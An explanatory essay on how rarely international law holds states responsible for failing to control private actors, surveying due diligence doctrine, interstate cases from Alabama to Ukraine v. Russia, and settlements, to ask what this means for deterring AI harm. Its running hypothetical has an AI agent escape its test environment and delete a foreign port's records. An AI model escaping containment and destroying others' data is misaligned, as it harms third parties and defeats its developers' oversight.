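# How rarely states are held responsible for failing to control private actors, and what that means for deterring AI harm

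## When is a state answerable for harm that a private company causes abroad?

State responsibility is the branch of international law that determines when a state has broken an obligation to another state and what it owes as a result. Its core cases concern governments acting through their own officials, as when an army crosses a border or a customs service seizes a ship. However, private businesses such as manufacturers, shipping lines and software companies cause much of the harm that crosses borders. A state is not responsible for a company's conduct merely because the company has its offices there, but it can be responsible for its own failure to take reasonable care over what the company does. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because private companies in a few states develop the most capable systems.

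The main written account of this law is a set of articles on the responsibility of states for internationally wrongful acts. The International Law Commission (ILC), a United Nations body of 34 lawyers that codifies international law and helps it develop, finished them in 2001. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles in Resolution 56/83 but put off deciding whether to turn them into a treaty (Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin, 2026, *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission*). The Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, still had that question before it in November 2025 (United Nations, *Sixth Committee (Legal)*, page for that session). Although the articles are not a treaty, courts cite them and treat most of them as a statement of customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do in the belief that the law requires it.

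Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct that the law treats as the state's own breaches one of its obligations. A private company's act can lead to a claim against a state if the law treats the act as the state's, or if the state broke a duty of its own by letting the act happen. Suppose a company in state A builds AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools. During an internal trial, one agent escapes its test environment, enters the network of a port authority in state B and deletes the records the port uses to schedule ships. Nobody in A's government ordered the operation or wanted it.

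### Attribution

Attribution means treating an act as the state's own. A state answers for what its organs, such as ministries, courts, police forces and armies, do in their official capacity, even when they exceed their orders. The 2001 articles also attribute to the state the acts of firms that the law entrusts with public powers, such as a private company that runs a prison, the acts of people who follow the state's instructions or are under its direction or control, and conduct that a government later adopts as its own.

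The company in state A fits none of these descriptions. A's government may tax it, license it, buy its products and help pay for its data centres without directing the operation that did the damage. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, applied a strict test in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped a rebel force, but the court did not treat the force's abuses as American acts, because the United States lacked "effective control" of the operations in which the rebels committed them.

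Small changes to the facts would alter the answer. If A's intelligence service had hired the company to break into the port's network, A would be responsible for the intrusion itself. If a ministry had run the agent, A would probably also be responsible for the damage, even though the agent exceeded its operators' instructions, because a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority. The answer is less clear if A had hired the company for lawful work, such as testing A's own networks, and the agent strayed into B's. The ILC's commentary suggests that a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. The drafters had people in mind, and it is unclear how well these rules fit software that nobody told to misbehave.

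### Due diligence

If state B cannot attribute the intrusion to state A, it has to base its claim on the A government's failure to exercise due diligence, which is the reasonable care that a state must take to prevent, stop or punish harmful conduct that is not its own. B has to show that the source of the harm lay within A's reach and that A neglected it. It does not have to show that A's government was behind the intrusion, or settle whether a program can legally "act". An interstate due-diligence claim is a claim of this kind, brought by one state against another over conduct that the law does not attribute to the second state.

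*Due Diligence in International Law* (Ridings, 2025) traces the duty of due diligence to the late nineteenth century, when arbitrators reasoned that a state claiming exclusive authority over its territory must also protect the rights of other states there. Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, is the ILC's Special Rapporteur on the subject and prepares the reports from which the Commission works. In her account, the duty began with neutral states in wartime and with the protection of foreigners and diplomats, and arbitrators later applied it to cross-border pollution. The ICJ gave it its best-known wording in the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case: a state must not knowingly let others use its territory against the rights of other states.

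Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, meaning that a state must make a proper effort. It can meet this obligation even if harm occurs, and breach it even if none does. By contrast, a state that promises to destroy a stock of weapons by a fixed date breaks that promise if any remain, however hard it tried. The ILC included an obligation of conduct in a separate set of articles in 2001, on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Article 3 requires a state to take "all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm", or at least to minimise the risk. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that under the commentary this means best efforts, without any guarantee that harm will not occur. The underlying rule, known as the duty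 of prevention, is that a state must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to other states from activities under its jurisdiction or control.

The prevention articles have two limits that matter for AI. The harm at risk must be significant, by which the ILC meant more than detectable but not necessarily serious. Article 1 also requires that the harm arise through the "physical consequences" of an activity. A chemical spill clearly meets this requirement, but deleted scheduling records may well not. If the missing records caused two ships to collide, the collision might. State B could still argue that a wider customary duty covers its loss, but whether such a duty exists is disputed, as described below.

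A state can be at fault only if it had some awareness of the danger and some power to deal with it. UNIDIR draws both conditions from *Corfu Channel* and from the ICJ's later judgment on the hostages in Tehran. The fact that a harmful act began in a state's territory is not enough to show that its government knew of it. But the law also asks what the state ought to have known, which partly prevents governments from protecting themselves by never looking. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, Oyarzábal (2026) told his fellow ILC members that the test has long included the vigilance expected of good government, and that technological capability raises the threshold of what a state should know. On that reasoning, a government with its own AI testing laboratory would find it harder to plead ignorance than one without.

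States also differ in their power to act. Ridings describes a standard of diligence that varies with the risk, the urgency, the available technology and the state's means. In her summary of recent rulings, diligence includes adopting suitable rules and overseeing their enforcement, as well as taking emergency measures. The ICJ accepted in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that a state can break the law by failing to regulate private emitters.

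In the port example, suppose A requires developers to test their agents and report any escape, and its inspectors check that they do. The company conceals an earlier incident. When B telephones, A orders the trial shut down the same evening. B's port loses a week of trade, but A has probably not breached its duty. Suppose instead that the company had reported two similar escapes to A's regulator in the spring, that the regulator filed the reports without reading them, and that A left B's warnings unanswered for ten days while the agent kept operating. The damage to the port might be identical, but B would have a good argument that A failed in its duty. Most real cases will fall between these two, and the dispute will be about how much supervision was reasonable for a technology that few governments had yet learned to supervise.

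### What a state owes after a breach

If state B believes that state A is in breach, it has to invoke A's responsibility, which means formally holding A responsible. A protest or a critical speech is not enough. The 2001 articles on state responsibility then provide for five consequences.

| Consequence | What it requires | What it could mean for the port |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the breach | The state ends its wrongful conduct if it is continuing | A orders the company to shut the agent down |
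| Assurances of non-repetition | The state gives guarantees for the future, where circumstances call for them | A undertakes to inspect trials of this kind |
| Restitution | The state restores the earlier situation, if that is possible and not out of all proportion | A has the company hand back copied data and rebuild the records |
| Compensation | The state pays for financial loss that restitution does not make good | A pays for repairs and lost trade |
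| Satisfaction | The state acknowledges the breach, expresses regret or apologises; a court's declaration can also serve | A admits that it ignored the warnings |

The articles do not provide for fines or punitive damages. Compensation is based on the loss that the breach caused. Since A's breach is its lack of care, B can expect to argue over how much of the damage proper supervision would have prevented. Fedorov and colleagues report that the ILC returned to compensation for wrongful acts in the second half of its 2026 session, alongside due diligence. Lawyers call consequences such as compensation ex post responsibility because they follow a breach or a harm. Licences, inspections and reporting duties that apply before any harm occurs are ex ante regulation.

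### A duty of its own, or a standard for other duties?

All of this assumes that A owed B a duty of care over private computer operations, which lawyers dispute. Some regard due diligence as a free-standing duty that requires a state, in every field, to take reasonable care that nobody uses its territory to injure the rights of other states. Others regard it only as a standard for judging how well a state has complied with some other rule, such as the duty to prevent environmental harm or a treaty obligation to protect embassies. On this second view, a state owes no due diligence where no such rule exists.

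B can plead due diligence directly if it is a duty in its own right. If it is only a standard for judging whether a state has complied with another rule, B must first find a rule that protects a port's data against private intruders, but the rule with the most developed case law concerns pollution.

Ridings finds support for both readings. She says scholars seemed to prefer the yardstick by the early 2000s, but states have revived the older duty in their statements on how international law applies in cyberspace. She also identifies a less studied group of obligations that particular treaties create. She points out that the yardstick has legal force too, because a state violates international law if it falls short of that standard when carrying out a binding obligation. The disagreement is about which obligations exist for the standard to apply to.

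The evidence for a binding duty is mixed where computer networks are concerned. A UN group of government experts wrote in 2015 that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts by digital means, but it offered this as a voluntary norm. UNIDIR notes that some states consider the rule binding, but that states still disagree about its legal status and about how much harm should trigger it. Sceptical scholars reply that the rule has not become customary law, because too few states have acted on it in the belief that the law required them to.

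The International Law Commission (ILC) took up the whole subject of due diligence in 2025, and Ridings's first report (A/CN.4/792) followed in March 2026. The ILC's online guide, *Due diligence in international law* (2026), describes the report as preparatory. The report covers terminology and method, reviews earlier work, surveys material from the late nineteenth century onwards and lists the remaining questions, but does not propose rules. In *In a general manner*, Papadaki (2026) quotes a passage in which Ridings credits recent advisory opinions with making clear which factors decide whether a state has been diligent. Papadaki objects that the passage does not establish what those factors are. The criticism is fair as far as it goes, and those factors are what a government would most want guidance on.

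The Commission debated the report in July 2026. Oyarzábal warned that lawyers were conflating several ideas and proposed a way to separate them. The "no-harm" rule, by which a state must not allow harmful activities within its jurisdiction or control, would be the broad foundation. The duty of prevention would develop that rule for the environment, with a threshold of significant harm and a requirement to assess impacts. Due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state had complied. This scheme would not help the port much, because an attack on a network would fall outside the environmental rule and be covered only by the no-harm rule, which is the least settled of the three. Oyarzábal also reported that several states want a wider due diligence duty that reaches beyond the environment and has no threshold of significance.

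The question is unlikely to be settled soon. Ridings thought it premature to take a categorical position on whether due diligence belongs among the obligations of states or among the rules on responsibility for breaking them. Oyarzábal agreed, but noted that most states in the climate proceedings had connected it with obligations, and he asked for a more prescriptive second report. The Sixth Committee began debating the Commission's work on 26 October 2026, and the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* page for the session lists four meetings by 28 October, with no decision on due diligence. For now, an injured state's claim is strongest where an AI system causes significant physical damage or where a treaty already protects the target. A state claiming for lost data alone would have to persuade a court that the wider duty exists.

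Even if the duty were settled, it would be unclear whether it changes what governments do, because it is seldom enforced. Ministers in state A, deciding how closely to inspect the company, may accept that they owe other states reasonable care but also notice that states have rarely been held responsible for failing to take it.

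## How often has a state been held responsible for failing to control others?

The answer depends on which decisions are counted. A strict count includes only binding decisions in cases between states where a court or tribunal found that the defending state had failed to prevent, stop or punish conduct that the law did not attribute to it. This excludes advisory opinions, which are not binding and have no defending state, and investment arbitration, in which a foreign investor sues a government directly. French and Stephens (2014), in *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*, a survey for an association of international lawyers, report that many investment tribunals apply due diligence to a state's protection of foreign investments from third parties.

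Between 1872 and the end of 2024, courts and tribunals decided nine well-known disputes between states that meet the rule or come close to it. In each case, they could rule only because both states had consented in some form. Two states can consent by signing an agreement to submit a particular dispute, or by both joining a treaty with a compromissory clause, which sends disputes about that treaty to a court or tribunal. They can also both use the optional clause, by which a state accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance towards states that have done the same.

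| Case | Whose conduct | What the court or tribunal found | Begun; decided | Remedy | Basis of jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama* (United States v. Britain) | Confederate agents and British shipbuilders | Britain did not use due diligence to keep warships from leaving, arming or recruiting in its territory | 8 May 1871 (treaty); 14 September 1872 | $15.5 million in gold | Treaty made for the dispute |
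| *Trail Smelter* (United States v. Canada) | A private smelting company | Canada was responsible for damage by fumes; no finding that it had been careless | 15 April 1935 (treaty); 16 April 1938 and 11 March 1941 | $78,000 and limits on emissions, besides $350,000 agreed in the treaty | Treaty made for the dispute |
| *Corfu Channel* (Britain v. Albania) | Unidentified minelayers | Albania did not warn ships of mines it must have known about | 22 May 1947; 9 April 1949, compensation 15 December 1949 | £843,947 | Albania's letter accepting the case, then a special agreement |
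| *Tehran Hostages* (United States v. Iran) | Militants who seized the US embassy | Iran did not protect the embassy or end the seizure | 29 November 1979; 24 May 1980 | Order to free the hostages; compensation owed, but no sum fixed | Compromissory clauses |
| *Armed Activities* (Congo v. Uganda) | Rebel groups and private persons in occupied territory | Uganda did not prevent abuses and plunder | 23 June 1999; 19 December 2005, compensation 9 February 2022 | $325 million, which also covers the acts of Uganda's own troops | Optional clause |
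| *Bosnian Genocide* (Bosnia v. Serbia) | Bosnian Serb forces | Serbia did not prevent or punish genocide at Srebrenica | 20 March 1993; 26 February 2007 | Declaration and an order to hand over suspects | Compromissory clause |
| *Pulp Mills* (Argentina v. Uruguay) | Two foreign-owned pulp companies | Uruguay did not notify and negotiate before it approved the mills; no breach over pollution | 4 May 2006; 20 April 2010 | Declaration | Compromissory clause |
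| *South China Sea* (Philippines v. China) | Chinese fishing vessels | China did not stop unlawful fishing and the taking of endangered species | 22 January 2013; 12 July 2016 | Declaration | Compromissory clause |
| *Ukraine v. Russia* | People suspected of financing terrorism | Russia did not investigate information from Ukraine | 16 January 2017; 31 January 2024 | Declaration | Compromissory clause |

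A human rights lawyer could reasonably add borderline cases to the table, such as *Cyprus v. Turkey* (2001). In that case, the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had failed to investigate the fate of Greek Cypriots who went missing in 1974, although it did not find that Turkish forces had killed them. The table omits the case because regional human rights courts hear claims only against states that have joined their systems, and neither the United States nor China has done so.

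The total falls quickly as the rule tightens.

| What counts | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Any decision against a state arising from the conduct of others | 9 | All |
| A finding that the state failed to prevent, stop or punish | 7 | All except *Trail Smelter* and *Pulp Mills* |
| A fixed sum of compensation | 4 | *Alabama*, *Trail Smelter*, *Corfu Channel*, *Armed Activities* |
| A dispute about a private company's business | 2 | *Trail Smelter*, *Pulp Mills* |
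| A private company's business, with compensation | 1 | *Trail Smelter* |
| A private company's business, a finding of failure, and compensation | 0 | None |

Some of these figures depend on judgement. The shipyard that built the *Alabama* was a private business, so counting that case as one about a company would add one to each of the last three lines. However, the ship did its damage as a commissioned Confederate warship, so the case only loosely resembles one about a careless company. If procedural breaches do not count, *Pulp Mills* drops out of the total. *Ukraine v. Russia* might drop out as well, because Russia was at fault for not opening inquiries, and the court did not find that the suspects had financed anything.

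### Trail Smelter

The case closest to harm by an AI developer concerned a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. Its owner, the Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada, put up two 409-foot stacks in 1925 and 1927 and expanded production. The smelter's sulphur emissions rose from about 4,700 tons a month in 1924 to nearly 10,000 in 1930, and sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State, where it damaged crops and trees.

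The dispute began between the company and its neighbours, according to the awards reproduced in *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1952) on Trans-Lex, an online collection of legal texts. J. H. Stroh, who farmed a few miles south of the border, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that its fumes had done damage, and paid a number of farmers over the next two years or so. The payments stopped after residents formed a Citizens' Protective Association in August 1928. The association forbade members to settle without written consent from a majority of its board, but the tribunal left open whether this ended the payments.

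The United States had already raised the matter with Canada in June 1927, and in August 1928 the two governments referred it to the International Joint Commission, a standing body created under their 1909 treaty on boundary waters. Its findings did not bind them. The commission's *Injury to property in the State of Washington* (1931) put all damage up to 1 January 1932 at $350,000. The commissioners allowed nothing for lost taxes or local businesses' lost trade, which they thought "too remote and indefinite" to assess. They also recommended that the company keep building plants to turn its waste sulphur into sulphuric acid until the fumes did no damage across the border. The company told them that this programme would cost more than $10 million, most of which it had already spent.

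Emissions fell to 3,400 tons a month in 1932 because of the new plants and the Depression, but they were back at 6,800 tons by 1935. The United States complained again in February 1933. On 15 April 1935 the two governments signed a convention in Ottawa under which Canada would pay the $350,000 for damage before 1932. A tribunal of one American, one Canadian and a Belgian chairman would decide whether damage had continued, what compensation was due, whether the smelter had to stop causing damage, and what controls it should operate under. The tribunal was to apply American law on similar questions as well as international law.

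The United States claimed about $2.1 million, including interest. In April 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000, less than 4 per cent of that, for damage to cleared and uncleared land between January 1932 and October 1937. It rejected the claims for livestock, property in the town of Northport and local businesses. It also refused to award the cost of the American government's investigations, which the United States had claimed as damages for a violation of its sovereignty.

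The tribunal did not yet know enough to design permanent controls, so the governments agreed to give it more time. Two scientists, one chosen by each side, supervised experiments at the smelter until October 1940 at Canada's expense. In its final award, on 11 March 1941, the tribunal found no damage since October 1937, so no more money was due. It also held, in a passage that later lawyers quote, that a state may not use its land, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, where the case is serious and the evidence clear and convincing. The tribunal knew of no international decision on air or water pollution, so it drew the principle largely from US Supreme Court cases between American states.

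The award also set hourly limits on the smelter's sulphur emissions, which varied with the season, the wind and the turbulence of the air. If the wind was unfavourable during the growing season and an instrument on the Canadian side recorded 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two consecutive 20-minute periods, the smelter had to cut its emissions by four tons of sulphur an hour, or shut down if the turbulence was bad. After 1942 either government could ask for changes, and if the other refused, a panel of scientists would decide. Canada also faced liability for later damage even if the smelter obeyed every limit, although payment depended on a further agreement between the governments.

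The tribunal held Canada responsible without finding that it had supervised the company badly. In 1938 it described the damage as something for which Canada had "assumed by the Convention an international responsibility". In 1941 it held Canada "responsible in international law for the conduct of the Trail Smelter" and said that Canada had a duty, apart from the convention, to make that conduct lawful. It never examined what Canadian officials had known in 1925, or what a careful government would have done about the stacks. French and Stephens quote an earlier book in which Stephens interprets the parties as having accepted a due diligence standard that took account of Canada's capacity to limit the damage. That interpretation fits the later law better than it fits the award, because the tribunal asked whether there was injury, how serious it was and how strong the proof was. Its permanent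 controls also made compensation possible even where everyone had taken care.

*Trail Smelter* is therefore weaker support for a claim about careless supervision than its fame suggests, though it is good evidence that two governments can impose detailed controls on a private firm. The conditions were unusually favourable. The smelter could not move, it released the same gas for years, and both governments had installed instruments that recorded the gas where it crossed the border. The tribunal also saw that an American company might one day injure Canadian interests in the same way. Even so, nearly 14 years passed between the first American approach to Ottawa and the final award, and Canada owed two sums totalling $428,000.

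### The Alabama claims

The largest early award went to the United States over ships that private yards in neutral Britain had built for the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states, during the American Civil War. Confederate agents ordered the ships in Liverpool and elsewhere and took them abroad to be armed. The ships then attacked American merchant shipping. French and Stephens recount that Britain at first refused to arbitrate, on the ground that it was the sole guardian of its own honour.

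Britain agreed to arbitration in 1871, on terms that settled much of the legal argument in advance. Trans-Lex's *Treaty between the United States and Great Britain, 1871 (Washington Treaty)* contains three rules for the arbitrators to apply. A neutral government had to use due diligence to prevent anyone in its territory from fitting out or arming a ship that it had reasonable ground to believe would fight a friendly power, and to keep such a ship from leaving. It could not let either side use its ports as a naval base or to recruit men. It also had to use due diligence to prevent anyone within its jurisdiction from violating these duties. Britain stated in the treaty that it did not accept the rules as the law in force during the war, but agreed that the arbitrators should assume it had undertaken to follow them. An argument in The Gazette, the British government's official newspaper, therefore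 described the obligation as a "voluntary undertaking" rather than an earlier international duty.

The treaty did not decide the case, however. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their own domestic affairs. The five arbitrators set a more demanding test, under which a neutral's care had to be "in exact proportion to the risks" that its failure would create for the warring sides. They looked at each ship separately, as the text of the award in Trans-Lex records. All five found against Britain on the *Alabama*. American diplomats had warned Britain while the ship was being built, and the government's order to detain it came too late to carry out. The arbitrators also rejected the excuse that British law had given ministers too little power to act.

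The other findings depended heavily on evidence about particular officials. Four of the five arbitrators found Britain at fault over the *Florida*. All five agreed that Britain was not at fault when the *Shenandoah* left London, but three held it responsible for what the ship did after secretly taking on crew in Melbourne. The tribunal cleared Britain over six other vessels and excluded five more for lack of evidence. It awarded the United States a single sum of $15.5 million in gold, but refused compensation for the cost of chasing the raiders and for lost future earnings. The *Alabama* findings matter for AI because they concern warnings that a government received and acted on too slowly, whereas *Trail Smelter* has no comparable finding.

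### The other seven cases

In *Corfu Channel*, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ never determined who had laid the mines. It held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and Albania had warned no one. Ridings observes in *La diligence due en droit international* that the word "knowingly" in the court's famous statement of the duty has no equivalent in the French text. The French therefore states the duty more broadly.

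In *Tehran Hostages*, the ICJ did not attribute the militants' initial attack on the American embassy in November 1979 to Iran. It still found Iran in breach, because Iran had a treaty duty to protect the embassy and its forces did nothing. Once Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation, the court treated the militants as agents of the state, so from that point the case no longer concerned a failure to control others.

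In *Armed Activities*, the court held Uganda, which had occupied the Congolese district of Ituri, responsible for killings and looting by its own soldiers. It also held Uganda responsible for its lack of "vigilance" in preventing abuses by rebel groups and plunder by private persons. The $325 million covers both kinds of breach, so nobody can say how much of it was for failing to control others. The court rejected Uganda's counterclaim that Congo had tolerated anti-Ugandan rebels on its territory.

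*Bosnian Genocide* separates attribution from due diligence more clearly than the other cases. The ICJ held that the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995 was genocide but was not Serbia's act. It still found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide, because Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and made no effort to use it. Serbia also broke its duty to punish genocide by failing to hand the general Ratko Mladić to the international criminal tribunal in The Hague. The court awarded no money because it had not been shown that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had tried to prevent it.

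In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina challenged Uruguay's approval of two mills on a river the countries share. A Spanish company planned one but never built it, and a Finnish company built the other. Uruguay had approved both before informing the joint river commission or completing negotiations with Argentina. The court declared that this breached Uruguay's obligations but rejected the pollution claim, because Argentina had not shown that the working mill caused the harm it alleged.

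China took no part in the *South China Sea* arbitration. The tribunal found that Chinese patrol ships had accompanied Chinese vessels fishing in waters where the Philippines held the rights and had done nothing to stop them. It also found that China had failed to prevent its fishers from taking endangered species such as giant clams. The Philippines had asked only for declarations.

Ukraine alleged before the ICJ that Russia had failed to stop the supply of money and weapons to armed groups in eastern Ukraine. The court rejected most of this claim, partly because it held that weapons were not "funds" under the treaty on terrorism financing. Of this claim, it upheld only the part about Russia's failure to investigate suspects whom Ukraine had named to it.

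### The claims commissions

Awards for failure to protect or punish were common at the General Claims Commission, which the United States and Mexico created by a convention signed in 1923. It heard claims dating back to 1868 by each country's citizens against the other's government. The governments presented the claims and were bound by the awards, so these were decisions between states. If each award for failure to protect or punish counts separately, the total in the first table rises well into double figures.

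The *Janes* claim shows how such cases worked. A dismissed employee shot Byron Janes, the American superintendent of a mine in Mexico, in 1918, and the local authorities made little effort to catch him. The commission held Mexico liable for failing to pursue and punish the killer, but not for the murder itself, and awarded Janes's family $12,000. It awarded $20,000 in *Youmans*, where a mob killed three Americans in 1880 and some of the soldiers sent to protect them joined the attack. The commission also found against the United States because authorities in Texas failed to try a man accused of killing a Mexican citizen.

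The commissioners found a breach in only some of the cases where a foreigner was harmed. French and Stephens identify several factors in these cases, including how firmly the state controlled the area, how predictable the harm was and how important the interest at stake was. In *Boyd*, where the nearest authorities were 50 miles from the attack, Mexico had not failed in its duty to protect, but it was liable because for days officials did nothing to find the attackers. In *Chapman*, the victim, an American consul, had told the Mexican authorities about a threat against him, which made the attack easier to foresee. The commission dismissed the *Neer* claim, ruling that a breach required conduct so poor that any reasonable and impartial person would recognise it as inadequate.

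The convention explains the number of awards more than any difference in the law does. Once it was in force, neither the United States nor Mexico had to persuade the other to accept a tribunal for each murder. Each claim was also small enough for a government to lose without much embarrassment. Claims in older arbitrations on similar terms could fail. In the *Wipperman* case of 1890, a commission rejected an American claim against Venezuela over an attack on a remote stretch of coast. All these claims concerned foreigners injured inside the state that had failed to protect them, whereas in the earlier example the port's loss occurs in its own country.

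### Did agreement come before compensation?

*Alabama* and *Trail Smelter* suggest that injured states recover money when the other side has already agreed to a tribunal and conceded much of the case. Before the *Trail Smelter* arbitrators met, Canada had accepted liability for damage done before 1932 and fixed the amount it would pay. In *Alabama*, Britain had already accepted the rules by which the tribunal would judge it. The claims commissions also fit this explanation, although the states in those cases had agreed only to the forum and left responsibility to be decided case by case.

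*Corfu Channel* fits it less well. Albania accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction and signed a special agreement, but it conceded nothing about the mines. It later denied that the court could set the amount of compensation and did not attend the hearings on it. *Armed Activities* does not fit at all. Uganda had accepted the optional clause in 1963, decades before the war, and it contested both its responsibility and the amount. So a state can win money without an agreement made for the particular dispute, but this happened in only one of the nine cases, and in that case Uganda's own army had also done much of the harm.

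None of the five cases that rested on a compromissory clause led to a monetary award, but the clauses were not to blame. The Philippines did not ask for compensation, the United States and Iran settled before the court fixed an amount, and Bosnia's claim failed on causation. Agreeing to arbitrate may also partly reflect a government's existing wish to settle. Britain and Canada each had to live with a large and important neighbour, and both might have paid something even without a tribunal.

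## Does the small number of cases mean that the law is weak?

The number of decisions is a poor guide to how often governments fail to control private actors, because judgments cover only some disputes. There have been nine in about 150 years, which is few for a duty that is supposed to apply to every state. But a state that is plainly at fault has reason to pay before a court rules against it, and no case begins if no court has jurisdiction or the injured state would rather not raise the matter.

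The small number of cases has three plausible explanations. On the compliance view, most governments take reasonable care most of the time, which leaves little to litigate. This is consistent with serious accidents, since complex industries will have some however good the inspectors are. On the settlement view, governments do breach the duty, but they negotiate, pay or change their practices to avoid a claim. On the silence view, governments breach the duty and the injured states do not pursue the matter, because a claim is expensive or because others could later use it against them.

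To tell these views apart, a researcher would need a list of cross-border harms that records, for each one, whether the government at the source had been careless, whether a court could have heard a claim, whether the injured state formally made one, and who paid. If the compliance view is right, inquiries should mostly clear the governments. If the settlement view is right, states should pay without a ruling, and pay more where the claim is strong and a court could hear it. If the silence view is right, there should be cases with serious damage and evidence of carelessness but no claim, especially where the injured state has similar industries of its own.

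No such list appears to exist, and no published study seems to count how often states have invoked responsibility for a failure of due diligence, as opposed to how often they have won a judgment. The nearest substitute is a survey of treaties, rulings and payments that the UN Secretariat prepared for the International Law Commission (2004). It describes incidents without counting them. According to the survey, states seldom dealt with liability for lack of due care after the *Alabama* award, except over the protection of foreigners. Counting would also be hard because governments keep many diplomatic notes confidential.

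Five well-known disputes that ended without a judgment offer a rougher test.

| Dispute | Who ran the activity | Who could have claimed | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 954 satellite (1978) | The Soviet government | Canada | C$3 million from the Soviet Union |
| Chernobyl reactor (1986) | The Soviet government | European states with damage from fallout | None to foreign states |
| Sandoz warehouse fire (1986) | A private Swiss company | West Germany, France, the Netherlands | 43 million Swiss francs from the company |
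| Aerial herbicide spraying (claim filed in 2008) | The Colombian government | Ecuador | US$15 million from Colombia |
| Colonial Pipeline ransomware (2021) | Criminals believed to be in Russia | The United States | None from Russia |

### Settlements without a judgment

Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris. Early in 1979, Canada claimed about C$6 million, relying on the Space Liability Convention and on what it called a general principle of absolute liability for very dangerous activities. According to *After the Fall*, a study of the claim in the McGill Law Journal, Canada asked only for the extra costs of the clean-up, leaving out staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway, and did not ask for interest. Talks began almost a year later and took three sessions.

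The two governments signed a protocol in Moscow on 2 April 1981. Its text, in the UN space office's collection *Bilateral and Multilateral Agreements Governing Space Activities*, provides for C$3 million "in full and final settlement of all matters connected with" the satellite's disintegration. The protocol does not expressly acknowledge legal liability, so each government could describe the payment in its own way. Canada's announcement, which Japan's space agency JAXA reproduces, described the protocol as settling a claim for damages.

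Ecuador sued Colombia at the ICJ in March 2008 over aerial herbicide spraying of coca crops near the border. Ecuador said the spray had drifted into its territory, destroying crops and making farmers ill. The governments reached an agreement on 9 September 2013, and EcoAméricas' *Colombia, Ecuador reach aerial-spray accord* reports that Ecuador withdrew the case five days before oral hearings were due. The International Court of Justice's (2013) order closing the case records some of the terms. Colombia accepted a no-spray zone, rules for its operations elsewhere and continuing exchanges of information. A joint commission would check whether herbicide still drifted into Ecuador, and the zone could gradually shrink if none did.

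Ecuador obtained money, monitoring and limits on the spraying just before Colombia would have had to defend the programme in open court. A judgment might have given Ecuador less, as *Pulp Mills* suggests, where Argentina won only a declaration. In a larger example from the survey for the International Law Commission, Australia offered the island state of Nauru A$107 million in August 1993 to end a case about phosphate mining, a little over a year after the ICJ had refused to dismiss the claim. A count of judgments against states leaves out both results. On the settlement view, it therefore misses the main way in which responsibility works, because a government that expects to lose will usually try to avoid a ruling.

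Ecuador's government called its settlement with Colombia a complete victory in a press release, Business Wire's *Ecuador Wins Favorable Settlement from Colombia, Terminates Aerial Spraying Case*. But IPS's *Ecuador-Colombia Settlement Won't End Spraying* (2013) found that the deal's secrecy had angered people in the sprayed areas. Colombia's money was meant for investment there, but nobody had made clear how or when it would be invested.

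A more serious difficulty is that all three states paid to settle disputes over their own conduct. The Soviet Union launched the satellite, Colombia ran the spraying programme, and Australia administered Nauru with Britain and New Zealand during the mining. None could say that a private business had acted without the state's knowledge. Two of the claimants also had a case before the ICJ, and Canada had a treaty that made the launching state liable without proof of carelessness. A state harmed by a foreign company will seldom have either advantage.

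### When the company pays

The Sandoz fire is closer to the AI problem because a private firm caused the damage. On 1 November 1986 a warehouse owned by the chemical company Sandoz burned near Basel, and firefighters' water washed pesticides into the Rhine. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, puts the spill at more than 20 tonnes. The spill killed nearly all the eels along more than 400 kilometres of river and disrupted drinking water supplies in the Netherlands.

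Switzerland was also late to warn the other Rhine countries. The Los Angeles Times' *Swiss Admit Delay in Rhine Toxic Spill Alert* reported that the Swiss government conceded, at a meeting with officials from those countries, that a misunderstanding had delayed the international alert by 24 hours. Alphons Egli, the Swiss interior minister, said his government was ready to discuss damage claims and hoped to settle them without legal action. Sandoz eventually paid the 43 million francs, to Switzerland and the other affected countries, according to Swissinfo, the international service of Switzerland's public broadcaster. The authorities charged two firefighters over the pollution, but nobody from the company's management.

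No state sued Switzerland, and the lack of a court cannot fully explain why. Switzerland and the Netherlands had both accepted the ICJ's optional clause, so at least the Dutch government could have tried. Egli's offer suggests that Switzerland saw some risk of a claim, which supports the settlement view. But once the company had paid, Switzerland's neighbours had less reason to ask whether Swiss officials had inspected the warehouse properly or raised the alarm in time, and no court ever ruled on either question.

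Other companies have paid in the same way. In 1972 a tanker unloading at a refinery in Washington State leaked 12,000 gallons of crude oil, which fouled five miles of Canadian beaches. The refinery's owner, Atlantic Richfield, paid for the clean-up. The International Law Commission's survey suggests that companies may pay without admitting liability because of pressure from their home government, public opinion or a wish to keep doing business. It adds that these pressures can create an expectation "stronger than a mere moral obligation".

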